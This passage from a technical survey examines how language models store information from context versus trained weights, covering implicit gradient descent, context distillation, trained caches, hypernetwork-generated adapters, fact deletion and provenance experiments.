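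The strongest evidence of this kind comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They started from a construction. Suppose the context contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the model has to predict y for a new x. As in the fast-weight layers, one gradient step on the squared error from a zero matrix amounts to linear attention. With the xᵢ as keys, the yᵢ as values and x as the query, it predicts

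(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and η = 0.4, the prediction for 3 is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which continues the pattern. The construction proves only that a layer could work this way.

They then trained a linear attention layer on a stream of random regression tasks, each with ten examples, and compared it with the construction. The trained layer had the same error as one gradient step and made almost identical predictions. Averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones didn't change the error, which suggests that training had found the same solution. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the shape of the error surface. A frozen model can therefore learn from its context by a procedure that matches a training step, at least for linear regression and without a softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues expected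 these findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

Arguments that trained and contextual belief are the same thing often use these equivalences as a premise. They also need the measured resemblance between learning from context and training, because the algebra alone gives an implied weight change even when the context is noise. So far, those measurements come mostly from small models doing regression. Still, the algebra does refute the claim that a document cannot give a model a belief because it leaves the weights unchanged, since for any one answer the model behaves exactly as if the weights had changed.

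### Trained weights as a list of examples

The translation in the other direction uses the fact that gradient descent changes a linear layer by adding outer products, in pretraining as in test-time training. Each training example adds eₜxₜᵀ, where xₜ is the layer's input and eₜ, the error signal, is the correction to the layer's output that would reduce the loss, scaled by the learning rate. After T examples,

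W = W₀ + Σ eₜxₜᵀ

and so for a new input x

Wx = W₀x + Σ eₜ(xₜ·x)

The last sum is attention without a softmax, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) studies this form of a trained layer, which mathematicians have known since the 1960s. The simple form is exact for plain gradient descent but does not hold for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately.

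On this description, every training passage that placed the firm in Lyon added an entry to a long list. A question about the address produces an input similar to the keys of those entries, so their values push the output toward "Lyon". Each value is a correction, so a passage that the model already predicted well added a value close to zero. An input orthogonal to every key would produce only W₀x, the output of the untrained layer.

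To see which entries matter, Irie and colleagues recorded every input to each layer while they trained small networks. A network that learned to read handwritten digits with 97% accuracy had 384,000 entries per layer. For images it classified correctly, they added up the attention given to the training examples of each digit. In the last layer, the correct digit received the most attention 84.7% of the time. In a small language model, a sentence about an ironclad warship attended most strongly to training passages about other warships. A similarly structured passage about a singer was not among the top matches.

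They then trained the digit network on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. The list still contained all the digit examples. Masking the clothing entries would restore the old performance, because the remaining entries add up to the old matrices. Accuracy fell because images of digits also matched the clothing examples. For example, a clear "1" strongly matched pictures of dresses, which had the label 3, and the network read it as a "3". Overlapping keys cause the same interference in a fast-weight matrix.

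The masking is hypothetical, however. A trained network stores W and not the list, and many different lists add up to the same W. Irie and colleagues had to save the entries during training, and their method can't recover them from a finished model. So Lyon is a set of stored examples only in the sense that Ghent is a weight change, because in both cases the mathematics describes an object that the computer does not hold. A transformer's cache does hold an entry for the word "Ghent", which the model can look up again, while Lyon exists only as part of a sum. In a purely fast-weight layer, which keeps no entries, Ghent also exists only as part of a sum.

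### What AI editors wrote into the weights

If a prompt's effect is close to a fixed weight change, we should be able to write that change into a model and drop the prompt. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, asked four AI systems to do this: Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. Each system could read and overwrite the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, but could not use gradients and could run the model at most 50 times. It received 16 examples of a task, such as giving a word's antonym, naming a country's capital or adding seven to a number. The edited model then had to do the task with no examples in its prompt. The instructions to the four systems did not mention in-context learning.

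In 89 of 138 annotated runs, the editor's main strategy was to reproduce the effect of a prompt's examples. It ran the model with and without the examples, measured how they shifted the internal state at the last token, and wrote that shift into the weights. The shift is a task vector, which is closely related to the function vectors described earlier. In its sparsest form, the edit changed a nearly unused unit of a feed-forward layer so that its key responds to the prompt's format and its value adds the task vector. The median edit by Fable 5.1 changed 8,512 of the model's 494 million parameters.

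This is weaker evidence than an independent rediscovery, because the editors knew the research and checked that it applied. In 95 runs, the editor used the term "task vector" or "function vector" unprompted. Another language model classified the strategies, and no human validated its classifications, but Skianis and Likas also examined the weights directly and found the key-and-value unit in 32 of 87 completed edits.

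The finished edits worked about as well as the examples. The unedited model scored 0.3% without examples and 89.3% with them, and the four editors' averages ranged from 88.5% to 93.0%. Counting unfinished runs lowers that range to 80.5% to 92.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples scored 86.5% to 88.2%. A fixed version of the patch from Dherin and colleagues' theorem scored only 12.8%, though Skianis and Likas acknowledge that a better implementation might score higher.

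Rewording the prompt revealed differences between the methods. The editors had been given prompts labeled "Input" and "Output", and Skianis and Likas then posed the same tasks as questions and answers.

| Accuracy (%) | Original wording | Question-and-answer wording |
|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3 | 89 |
| Edits by Fable 5.1 | 88.5 | 13 |
| Edits by Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 31 |
| Gradient training of a rank-one change | 88.2 | 48 |

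Part of the failure came from the instructions. When Skianis and Likas told GPT-6 Astra that they would score its edits on four wordings and showed it all four, its average across them rose from 32% to 78%. But on five other wordings, the new edits scored 20.9%. Fine-tuned models scored 17.1 to 29.8% on these five, while examples in the prompt, rewritten to match each wording, scored 79.9%.

That last comparison favors the prompt, because the prompt's examples changed along with the question. Even so, weight changes made from 16 examples, whether by an editor or by gradient descent, gave the right answers mainly in the format they were made for. If a belief is a pattern that holds steady across wordings, the information in the prompt was closer to a belief than the same information in the weights. However, the tasks were short word and number mappings, and nobody in the study tried to write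 a single fact into the weights, such as the firm's new address.

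## Saving, resetting and removing what the context wrote

A conversation normally leaves no trace in a language model. When it ends, the software deletes an ordinary transformer's key-value cache or resets a recurrent model's state to its starting value, usually zero. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) point out in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* that starting from zero is equivalent to having read nothing.

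This reset is not mathematically necessary, because a recurrent update works from any starting state, including the one left by the previous conversation. If a recurrent model reads one text, saves its full state and reloads it before a second text, it computes exactly what it would have computed on the two texts joined. If it read on Monday that the firm's office had moved to Ghent, it can still answer "Ghent" on Friday from the saved state. The association does not fade in storage, because the decay gates act only when the model processes a token, so the same tokens weaken it equally whether the user supplies them in an hour or over a year.

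### Carrying a state over

Models often handle an inherited state badly because they were never trained with one. Mamba-2's developers trained it on texts of about 2,000 tokens, each starting from a zero state. In the version with 130 million parameters, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that the spread of the numbers in the state almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192. They argue that recurrent models overfit to the states that occur in training and fail when a longer text produces different ones.

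Buitrago Ruiz and Gu addressed this by starting training sequences from the final state of an unrelated sequence. After 500 such steps, about 0.1% of the original training budget, models trained on 2,000 tokens could process 128,000. To measure how much old text influenced new predictions, they compared a model's predictions after a full text with its predictions after only the recent part. In the original 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the opening tokens still had a large effect after 8,192 tokens, and the extra training corrected this. Without it, an old document might distort the answers of a model that carried its state from one conversation to the next, even on an unrelated subject.

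*MoNe* (Cho, Chae and colleagues, 2026) builds a reusable memory by attaching small fast-weight networks to a frozen transformer, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The networks take a gradient step for every 512 tokens of a document, and the transformer then answers from the question and the memory alone. Answering does not change the memory, so one saved copy can serve many questions. New text can also be added without rereading the old text. Reading 128,000 tokens took 149 trillion arithmetic operations and answering a question took 0.64 trillion, compared with 786 trillion for processing the whole text in the prompt.

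At that length, the memory found 96% of items hidden in the text, while the transformer found 28% with the text in its prompt. This comparison favors the memory because the transformer's context window was only 32,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the memory found 100% and the transformer 94%.

A saved state of this kind is hard to classify. *LiveMem* (2026), which keeps a recurrent network's state matrix as a long-running memory, says the method could be called either parametric or a form of latent memory, and does not choose between them.

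### Memories that change at different speeds

A designer can also give a model several memories and reset or update each on its own schedule. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes a model as a set of learning processes with different update frequencies. Its Continuum Memory System gives each block of memory its own frequency. For example, one block might change every 1,000 tokens and another every 100,000. The sentence about Ghent would affect the fast block almost at once. It would reach the slow block later, as a small part of an update covering all 100,000 tokens. Frozen weights are the limiting case, with an update frequency of zero.

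Many ordinary training methods already include a faster memory called momentum, a running average of past gradients that is multiplied by a number such as 0.9 at each step. This multiplication is a decay gate, so the half-life formula for recurrent states applies, and at 0.9 it gives a half-life of 6.6 steps. *Nested Learning* calculates that gradients older than about 43 steps contribute around 1% of the average. Momentum therefore gives training little protection against forgetting older material. The paper proposes replacing the running average with a delta rule or a small network, but does not present forgetting as solved.

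In a model with several update speeds, how long a belief lasts is a matter of degree. A claim could remain after its conversation ends and still disappear long before the developer retrains the model.

### Context distillation

An ordinary transformer has no recurrent state to save. Its operators could store the whole key-value cache, but *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) puts its size at 84 GB for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 128,000 tokens in context. Researchers have therefore looked for something smaller that can replace a text.

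The most direct method is context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a text as it would answer with it. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, define it as

minimize KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x) )

Here c is the text, x a question and y an answer. The original model p is given the text, and the modified model p′ answers without it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the answer probabilities of p′ are from those of p. Gradient descent changes p′ until its answers match those of p.

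The changes usually go into a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights frozen. For a trained matrix W, the adapter supplies

W′ = W + BA

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The product BA is a sum of r outer products, so an adapter of rank 8 adds eight of the same kind of table that a fast-weight layer adds for each token. *RoDeL* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which each document gets its own adapter before anyone asks a question about it.

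Distilling a passage into an adapter is hard when the questions about it are not known in advance. Charakorn and colleagues distilled 100 passages from SQuAD, a reading test, into adapters for Gemma-2-2B. The table gives accuracy as a share of the model's accuracy with the passage in its prompt. The last row shows their own method, which does not distill each passage separately.

| How the adapter was made | Share of in-prompt performance | Time per passage |
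|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 98.8% | 9 seconds |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 50.6% | 129 seconds |
| Distillation on 50 generated questions | 60.1% | 312 seconds |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 65.0% | 631 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.09 seconds |

A few seconds of training can make a model answer one known question almost as well as the text would, but ten minutes of training on other questions about the same passage achieved only about two-thirds of that. So a model whose adapter lets it give Ghent as the firm's address may still be unable to answer other questions from the document, such as which country the firm has moved to.

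In *InfiniteICL*, Cao, Cai and Lam (2025) propose repeating this kind of conversion as a model works, to turn temporary knowledge from the context into permanent changes to its parameters. They compare the context to short-term memory and the parameters to long-term memory.

### Trained caches

Eyuboglu and colleagues store the distilled text in a cache instead of an adapter. Their Cartridge is a set of key and value vectors that takes the place of a prompt of, say, 2,048 tokens. The vectors start as the cache of the document's opening tokens. Gradient descent then changes them directly, while the model's weights stay frozen.

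How useful the cache is after this training depends on the text it is trained on. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cache to predict the document word by word, it memorized the text almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than an ordinary cache. But the model did poorly on questions that required anything other than reciting the text. They got better results by having the model converse with itself about pieces of the document and training the cache to reproduce those conversations by context distillation. The opening prompts asked for summaries, questions, practical uses and creative work, among other things.

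The resulting caches worked as well as putting the full text in the prompt on long-document tests, while using 38.6 times less memory on average. They also worked for a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, although the model's window held only 128,000 tokens. Making a cache of this quality for an 8-billion-parameter Llama took about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors, far longer than reading the document.

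Two caches can also work together. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained separate caches on the annual reports of companies including AMD and Pepsi, then placed them side by side without further training. The model could then answer questions that needed both reports, and did much better than with one cache alone.

They also stored the same material in LoRA adapters. As the adapters grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With caches of up to 0.96 GB, it fell only to 54.3%. Writing one document into the weights can evidently disturb a lot of unrelated knowledge.

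A Cartridge separates features that go together in an ordinary transformer. It occupies the same place as contextual information, but it is trained by gradient descent. It lasts as long as someone keeps the file, and an operator can load that file into any number of copies of the model. Its vectors no longer correspond to the words of the document, so the model can't refer back to the original sentence about Ghent.

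### Networks that write the adapter

Doc-to-LoRA does the training for distillation in advance. Charakorn and colleagues used context distillation to train a 309-million-parameter hypernetwork (a network that outputs weights for another network) on a very large collection of documents, questions and answers. The frozen language model then processes each new document once, and the hypernetwork turns the model's internal activations into a rank-8 adapter for every layer, without gradient descent.

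On the full SQuAD test, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the performance it has when the passage is in the prompt. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from long documents, it reached about 85%. Distillation on 25 generated questions reached 75% on 2WikiMultihopQA and took almost eight minutes per document, while the hypernetwork took about a fifth of a second.

Charakorn and colleagues also hid a four-digit number in long texts. Their hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, yet the adapted model recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens. That is well beyond Gemma's own 8,000-token window. For long inputs, the method cuts the text into pieces, makes an adapter for each and joins them:

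BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₖAₖ

The whole document is written by adding terms, as in linear attention, but each term covers a piece of up to several thousand tokens instead of a single token. Because the pieces do not depend on each other, the sum does not record their order.

One side effect may come from the training data. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the adapted model may assume any later question concerns the document, because the training questions always did.

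Several groups have developed the approach further. *SHINE* (2026) makes the language model part of the hypernetwork, and *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the weights for all layers together. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) produced adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model. On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model's top guess for the next token was right 84.9% of the time, against 63.4% without the adapter. The model received the correct preceding tokens at every step, so these figures are weaker evidence of how well it answers questions freely.

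*Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) updates a fixed-size recurrent state after each session with a user, and a network then turns this state into an adapter. The user's correction about Ghent would be in the recurrent state between sessions and in a weight change during them.

An adapter can be used alongside the text. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) cites evidence that adapters and text in the prompt largely complement each other. Charakorn and colleagues saw a small gain from combining them on two tests with long documents, but not on the short passages. The long documents could exceed the model's context window, so the adapter may have supplied information that didn't fit in the prompt.

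### Patches from a formula

The remaining route calculates a weight patch without gradient descent or a trained generator. An exact patch exists for any single question, as shown earlier with implied weight changes, but it usually fails on the next question. *Transmuting prompts into weights* and *PatchKV* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead calculate one patch that approximately fits many tokens.

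Lee and colleagues first compress the key-value cache, which loses some information. They then run the model on a reference text twice, once with the full cache and once with the compressed one. In each block, let h be the features entering the output matrix W and z the part of the signal that bypasses it, and let h′ and z′ be the same quantities with the compressed cache. The patch ΔW should supply the difference:

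ΔW h′ ≈ W(h − h′) + (z − z′)

A single regression over all the reference tokens, with a penalty on large changes, gives ΔW directly. The software adds ΔW to W while users are asking about that document.

With 20% of the cache left, perplexity on SQuAD was 18.16 without the patch and 12.24 with it, compared with 8.79 for the full cache, so the patch removed about 63% of the increase in perplexity. That result used the document itself as the reference text. When Lee and colleagues used the model's own answers to general instructions instead, perplexity was 17.01, barely better than with no patch. Eyuboglu and colleagues found the reverse for trained caches. A patch that only fills gaps in an existing cache may need to cover every detail of the text, while a cache that replaces the text also has to support many kinds of question.

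PatchKV puts part of a document in the cache and part in the weights, and the model needs both. The Ghent sentence could be in either or split between them. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), defines in-parameter memory as any stored object that is used as parameters in a model's computation, including objects acquired while the model is in use. By that definition, information can become parametric long after training has ended.

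### Deleting one item

An operator can easily remove a whole saved object by deleting the state, cache or adapter file, which leaves the frozen model exactly as it was. It is harder to remove only part of what was saved, such as the outdated sentence about Lyon from a document that later moves the office to Ghent.

In a transformer, deleting the keys and values for that sentence leaves some of its influence in the cache. Above the first layer, every later token's entries depend on the earlier text, so the entries for page five contain information from page one. Chlon and Huang therefore require the software to rebuild every cache entry after the deleted passage, since blocking attention to the passage would not remove its influence on those entries. Deleting the last sentence of a document takes almost no computation, while deleting the first means reprocessing nearly the whole text. The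 result is exact in both cases, provided the text is still available.

A fast-weight matrix has no separate entries to delete, but one can try to subtract a write. In the running example, Lyon is (1, 0) and Ghent is (0, 1), and both use the key k. The additive rule leaves (1, 1) under that key. Subtracting Lyon's write gives

(1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1)

which is Ghent alone. With a decay gate, the software must subtract only what remains of the old write. If Lyon has faded to half strength, the matrix returns (0.5, 1), and the correct amount to subtract is (0.5, 0).

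Under the delta rule, the matrix returns (0, 1) after page five, because the write for Ghent has already removed Lyon. The same subtraction now gives

(0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)

which is wrong. The second write was (−1, 1), and it would have been (0, 1) if the document had never mentioned Lyon. Removing the first write leaves behind a correction for something that is no longer there.

The correct amount to subtract follows from the form of the delta rule that *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* also uses:

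W ← W(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Each later token multiplies everything already in W by its own factor (I − βkkᵀ). If D is the change that the unwanted token made, then what remains of it at the end is

D(I − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ)(I − β₂k₂k₂ᵀ)…

with one factor for each later token. In the example, D = (1, 0)kᵀ, and the one later write has the same key and β = 1. Since kᵀ(I − kkᵀ) = 0, nothing of Lyon remains, and the right amount to subtract is zero. If the write for Ghent had used β = 0.5, the matrix would return (0.5, 0.5). Half of Lyon would remain, and subtracting (0.5, 0) would correctly leave (0, 0.5).

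The most recent write is easier to undo. If the sentence about Ghent turns out to be the mistake, subtracting its write of (−1, 1) from (0, 1) gives (1, 0) and restores Lyon. But this requires a record of the write, because the final matrix no longer contains Lyon.

This arithmetic assumes that deleting the sentence would not change the other tokens' keys, values and write strengths. That holds in the first layer, but in deeper layers they depend on earlier text, just as cache entries do. In a nonlinear memory such as TTT-MLP, or in TTT-E2E, there isn't even a simple product of factors, because each gradient depends on the current weights in a more complicated way. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu note that there is no straightforward way to remove earlier parts of a sequence from a recurrent state. The dependable method is to save the state before the doubtful passage, then restore it and reprocess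 the text that followed the passage.

Adapters made in pieces are an exception, though only whole pieces can be removed. If the hypernetwork processed each piece of a document separately, removing one piece's term BᵢAᵢ from the sum leaves exactly the adapter the other pieces would have produced. But a piece can be 8,000 tokens long, so this would remove much more than one address.

### Corrections inside an adapter

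People more often correct a document than delete from it. In *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an adapter is produced from a document followed by its corrected version. Their benchmark, MUSE-Bench, has about 3,000 texts and 13,000 questions. For each text, they changed some facts, adjusted any others that depended on them, and added the new version after the old one. The correct answer was always the one that matched the new version.

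Doc-to-LoRA often failed to follow the correction. Its answers, scored by another language model, averaged 34.5 out of 100 across two base models and five datasets. But the adapter usually still contained the current information. When Shi and colleagues gave the model the correct preceding words and checked its guesses for the next one, its top guess recovered 45.9% of the reference answers' content, and its top five guesses recovered 71.8%. The model tended to rank outdated words above the current ones.

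Their remedy, PLUME, uses subtraction without trying to delete anything. It makes one adapter from the old text and another from the full history, and combines them:

ΔW = α·ΔW_full + β·(ΔW_full − ΔW_old)

The difference in brackets is what the correction changed, and the formula strengthens it. In the additive example, the full history gives (1, 1) and the old text gives (1, 0). With α = β = 1, the result is (1, 2), so Ghent now outweighs Lyon, but Lyon keeps its original strength. Real adapters are more complex, but the same principle applies.

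PLUME also finds the part of the text that best matches each question and makes a separate adapter from it, preferring later text when two parts match about equally well. Together these steps raised the average score to 53.4. They also require the operator to keep the original text and consult it for every question, so the system regains access to its source, although the model receives only adapters.

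### Removing a fact from trained weights

The trained belief that the firm is in Lyon presents the same problem as the delta rule, on a far larger scale. Each gradient step in pretraining depends on the weights that all earlier steps produced. If an article taught the model the firm's location, later steps built on that knowledge or corrected it. Even with a complete record of training, subtracting the article's step would leave those later adjustments behind. Exact removal would require restoring a copy of the model from before the first article that stated the fact, then repeating the rest of training without any such articles. If the fact appeared throughout the training data, that could mean repeating almost the entire run.

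In practice, researchers edit the finished weights, which only approximates the model that different training data would have produced. Slocum and colleagues' test showed how shallow such an edit can be. More recently, Shi and colleagues used the editing method AnyEdit to put their updated facts into the weights of Qwen3. On three of the five datasets, the edited model scored lower than the unedited model given no text. On SQuAD, for instance, it scored 12.4, compared with 15.2 for the unedited model and 37.3 for Doc-to-LoRA. These facts came from supplied documents, so the test shows how hard it is to write new information into trained weights and is only indirect evidence about removing old facts.

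After a user deletes the document about Ghent, the model answers Lyon again. But if someone removes Lyon from the weights, the model has no earlier answer to return to, and it may guess from whatever other information it has about the firm.

A fact is not hard to remove just because it is stored in weights. An operator can add the Ghent adapter to the model's matrices and later subtract it, which restores the original weights apart from rounding errors, provided nobody has trained the model in between. Updates from training done while the adapter is in the weights depend on it, and subtracting the adapter does not correct them, as in the (−1, 1) example.

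## Whether the model can tell encoded context from prior knowledge

The operator can subtract the Ghent adapter because it also exists as a separate file, but the model computes only with the sum of the old and new weights. Can the model still tell that Ghent came from a document and Lyon from training? The source of a piece of information is usually called its provenance.

An ordinary transformer has some evidence of where information came from, because the document's tokens are still in its cache, often after a marker that opens the user's turn. A gradient step on the same document leaves no comparable evidence, because the loss has no term for when the document arrived or who supplied it.

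### Lower loss without recall

A model can report the source of a fact only if it can produce the fact, which it may fail to do. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) invented access codes, such as "parvon-522" for a "keldon-archive". They took one gradient step on a LoRA adapter for each fact and removed the sentence that stated it. Then they asked for the code directly, with a reworded question, and after a delay.

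The loss on the sentence fell by about 1.0 to 1.2, and the loss on the right answer by 0.46 to 0.71, but none of the models produced a single code. A loss can fall a long way before the right answer becomes the most likely one. In one case, the loss on the right answer fell from 5.29 to 4.70, which corresponds to a rise in probability from 0.5% to 0.9%, and the model kept answering "1234567890".

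More training improved recall. After 16 steps, the smallest model gave the right code 73% of the time when asked directly and 54% when the question was reworded, but its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 98% to 10%. The models also failed to take in corrections. When a second sentence replaced an old code with a new one, the models trained with one step did not give either code in any of the 72 cases. When the correction was in the prompt instead, they gave only the new code in 68 of the 72.

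Song and colleagues argue that researchers often treat the first kind of result, a lower loss, as if it showed memory. They sort the evidence into three levels:

- S, for stream or domain adaptation: after the update, the model predicts nearby text better or does better on the task at hand.
- B, for bridge: tests suggest that the model has stored or compressed the information, for instance because it can find a string hidden in a long text.
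- D, for deployment: something the model met once, such as a user's preference, changes its later behavior after the text is gone. The tests cover rewording, delay, conflicting information and damage to unrelated answers, as the claim requires.

The audit screened 41 papers available by April 2026 and assigned levels to 24. Ten had S evidence or fell between S and B, and eight had B evidence. The other six were at level D, but all are benchmarks for AI assistants' memory, so no test-time training method in the audit had reached that level. One author did all the coding and eight papers were borderline, so the exact counts are less reliable than the finding that no such method reached level D.

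The access-code experiment is a weak form of test-time training, since nobody had prepared the models to make use of a single step. We can infer little from it about TTT-E2E, whose outer loop provides that preparation. But it shows that a falling loss is poor evidence that a model has come to believe anything, if belief means a pattern in what the model states and does.

### Recalling a sentence and recognizing it

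Too few training steps can't be the whole explanation, because much harder training also fails. In *Encoding Context into LLM Weights*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) normally trained off-the-shelf Qwen3.5 models on each text until every token had a loss below 0.1, or a probability above 90%. They changed only the last feed-forward layer. The texts averaged about 11 tokens, for example "The registry code of Korvustre Wharf is GC-483."

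They removed the text and tested 197 such statements in two ways. For recall, they named the wharf and asked for its code. For recognition, they asked "What information were you just told?" and counted an answer as correct only if it included the wharf, the kind of code and the code itself. The table compares plain training on the text with a method that also gives each text an identifier and includes that identifier in the prompt.

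| Accuracy (%) | Recall, plain | Recall, with identifier | Recognition, plain | Recognition, with identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.1 | 52.3 | 0.5 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6 | 40.1 | 2.0 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.5 | 75.6 | 0.0 | 98.0 |

Models with the sentence in their prompt did almost perfectly on these tasks. Plain training made the model very likely to finish the sentence once it had begun writing it, but neither question begins with the start of the sentence. A generic instruction to recall earlier context raised recall in the 27B model to 15.7%, but recognition stayed at zero.

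With further plain training, recognition reached 76.1% in the 4B model and 44.7% in the 27B model after 32 steps per text, while recall stayed below 4% in all three models. The models could often repeat the whole sentence when asked what they had been told, but could almost never give the code when asked for it. Recognition may therefore measure readiness to recite the sentence as much as any knowledge of where it came from. A model whose last layer has just been trained on one sentence might give that sentence in reply to many vague questions. The experiments did not test this by asking a vague question about something else.

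### What the identifier adds

The method with identifiers is called Addressable Context Encoding. Each text c gets a random label i, such as ctx-573277c6, and a description b. The description states that the text belongs to the current conversation, gives its time and label, and tells the model to treat it as context whenever the label appears. Training then minimizes two losses together:

−log p(c | i) − log p(b, c)

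The first part teaches the model to produce the text when given its label, and the second teaches it to produce the description followed by the text. The prompt for each question repeats the label. The shortest version of the prompt, used for the table above, only tells the model to recall that context and continue.

Wang and colleagues offer a simple argument for why a label should help. Suppose the weights hold four texts and each is equally likely to be the one wanted. Without labels, the four probabilities can add up to at most one, so the best even division gives each text 1/4. With labels, each text can have a probability of 1 under its own label. Counting trained knowledge as one more source, they prove that the average gain in log probability is at least

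I(text; source) − ε

where I measures how much the source reveals about the text, and ε is the error left after training. If half of all requests are for the encoded text and the rest are for trained texts that never coincide with it, I is one bit. That bit is the provenance, and plain training supplies no input that could carry it. The theorem covers reproducing texts, however, and doesn't guarantee that the model picks the right source for an arbitrary question.

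The models can use the label to locate a value in a text. When a value was hidden in a text of about 1,000 tokens, the correct label alone led them to it 84 to 100% of the time, compared with 1 to 8% for a false label of the same length. But on the short statements, a label without the description achieved little, with recall below 6% and recognition at 35.5% in the 4B model and 1.0% in the 27B model.

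The repair thus puts a marker back into the prompt. An operator who removes a document to save space has to keep a list of labels and show it to the model with every question, along with a reminder that the labels refer to earlier conversation. The operator tells the model the source in training and again in the prompt, so the model doesn't work it out for itself.

A small model, at least, can sometimes do without the marker. When Wang and colleagues kept the full training but left the marker out, recognition in the 4B model was 81.2%, almost the same as the 81.7% it reached with a longer version of the prompt. In the 27B model, it fell from 58.4% to 20.8%. The small model can manage without the marker because the description is in its weights along with the text, so it has stored a claim about the source as well as a fact. The method doesn't check that claim, and a description that presented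 an old encyclopedia article as today's conversation would presumably train just as well.

The gains on long documents varied by model. On questions about texts of 2,000 to 7,000 tokens, the method raised the score of another model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, from 14.0 to 19.2, close to the 21.2 it reached with the document in its prompt. The Qwen models scored below 10 with the method and about 20 with the document in the prompt.

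### Two capitals of Peru

The most demanding test requires a model to keep two beliefs apart. Wang and colleagues encoded 200 false statements that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as "The capital of Peru is Arequipa." They then asked each altered model two questions. One asked for the capital according to the context, even if that contradicted what the model believed, so the right answer was Arequipa. The other told the model to ignore the context and give the generally known capital, which is Lima. The model passed only if it answered both correctly.

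A model that ignores the encoded text answers Lima both times and fails. A model in which Arequipa has replaced Lima also fails, although it would have a perfect score on the first question. To pass, a model must have both answers available, and give Arequipa when asked what the text claims and Lima when asked what is true.

| Accuracy (%), with identifier | Encoded answer | Trained answer | Both |
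|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.0 | 33.5 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.0 | 39.0 | 36.5 |

The models nearly always followed the encoded text when told to, but usually couldn't give the trained answer when told to disregard that text. The prompt tells the model to recall the encoded text just before the question tells it to disregard it, but this conflict seems to explain little of the failure. Removing the reminder improved the trained answers only in the smallest model, from 25.5% to 31.5%, and made them slightly worse in the other two.

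Stopping training earlier helped more. When training stopped as soon as every token had a loss below 1.0, a probability of at least 37%, the 27B model got both answers right in 55.0% of cases and still followed the encoded text in 91.0%, but its recognition score dropped from 98.0% to 22.3%. With a stopping point of 0.2, the label hardly helped this model keep the two capitals apart. It got both answers right in 38.5% of cases with the label and 36.0% without it, though the label clearly helped the smaller models.

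The model can fail this test without having lost "Lima". Only the last feed-forward layer changed, so for the same prompt every earlier layer computes exactly what it did before, including any contribution to "Lima". The encoded text overrides that contribution in the last layer. Jeripity Venkata's tests showed that an ordinary prompt can also be hard to set aside, but there the sentence remained in the prompt, where the model could identify it as what to ignore.

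Plain training also never includes a case where the right response is to withhold the new sentence. The altered layer receives different inputs for the two questions and could in principle learn to treat them differently, but neither part of the training loss rewards this.

### The limits of one layer

A belief stored in the last feed-forward layer is hard to reason with, because the layer's output goes almost directly to the choice of the next token and no later layer can combine the new fact with anything else. The model can reason with the fact only after writing it down. This limitation showed in one test, where Wang and colleagues encoded an unanswered question, such as "What is the capital of Norway?", and later asked the model to recall and answer it. With the short prompt, the 27B model recovered the question in 43.5% of cases and answered it correctly in only 20.8%.

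Updating the attention parts of the last three layers instead raised accuracy on this task from 13.7% to 68.5% in the 9B model, and recall from 35.5% to 62.9%. Plain training also improved, but its best recall with any choice of layers was 23.9%, and its recognition with that choice was zero. The two-answer test was not repeated with other layers, so the 36.5% applies to only one layer and one stopping rule. Updating better-chosen layers might keep the two capitals more distinct.

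They also left out models that an outer loop had prepared for such updates, for the sound reason that this preparation can itself improve scores and hide what the encoding contributes. The results therefore describe ordinary models used in a way they weren't trained for. A model trained with examples of both questions might learn to separate the sources.

### Signals inside the network

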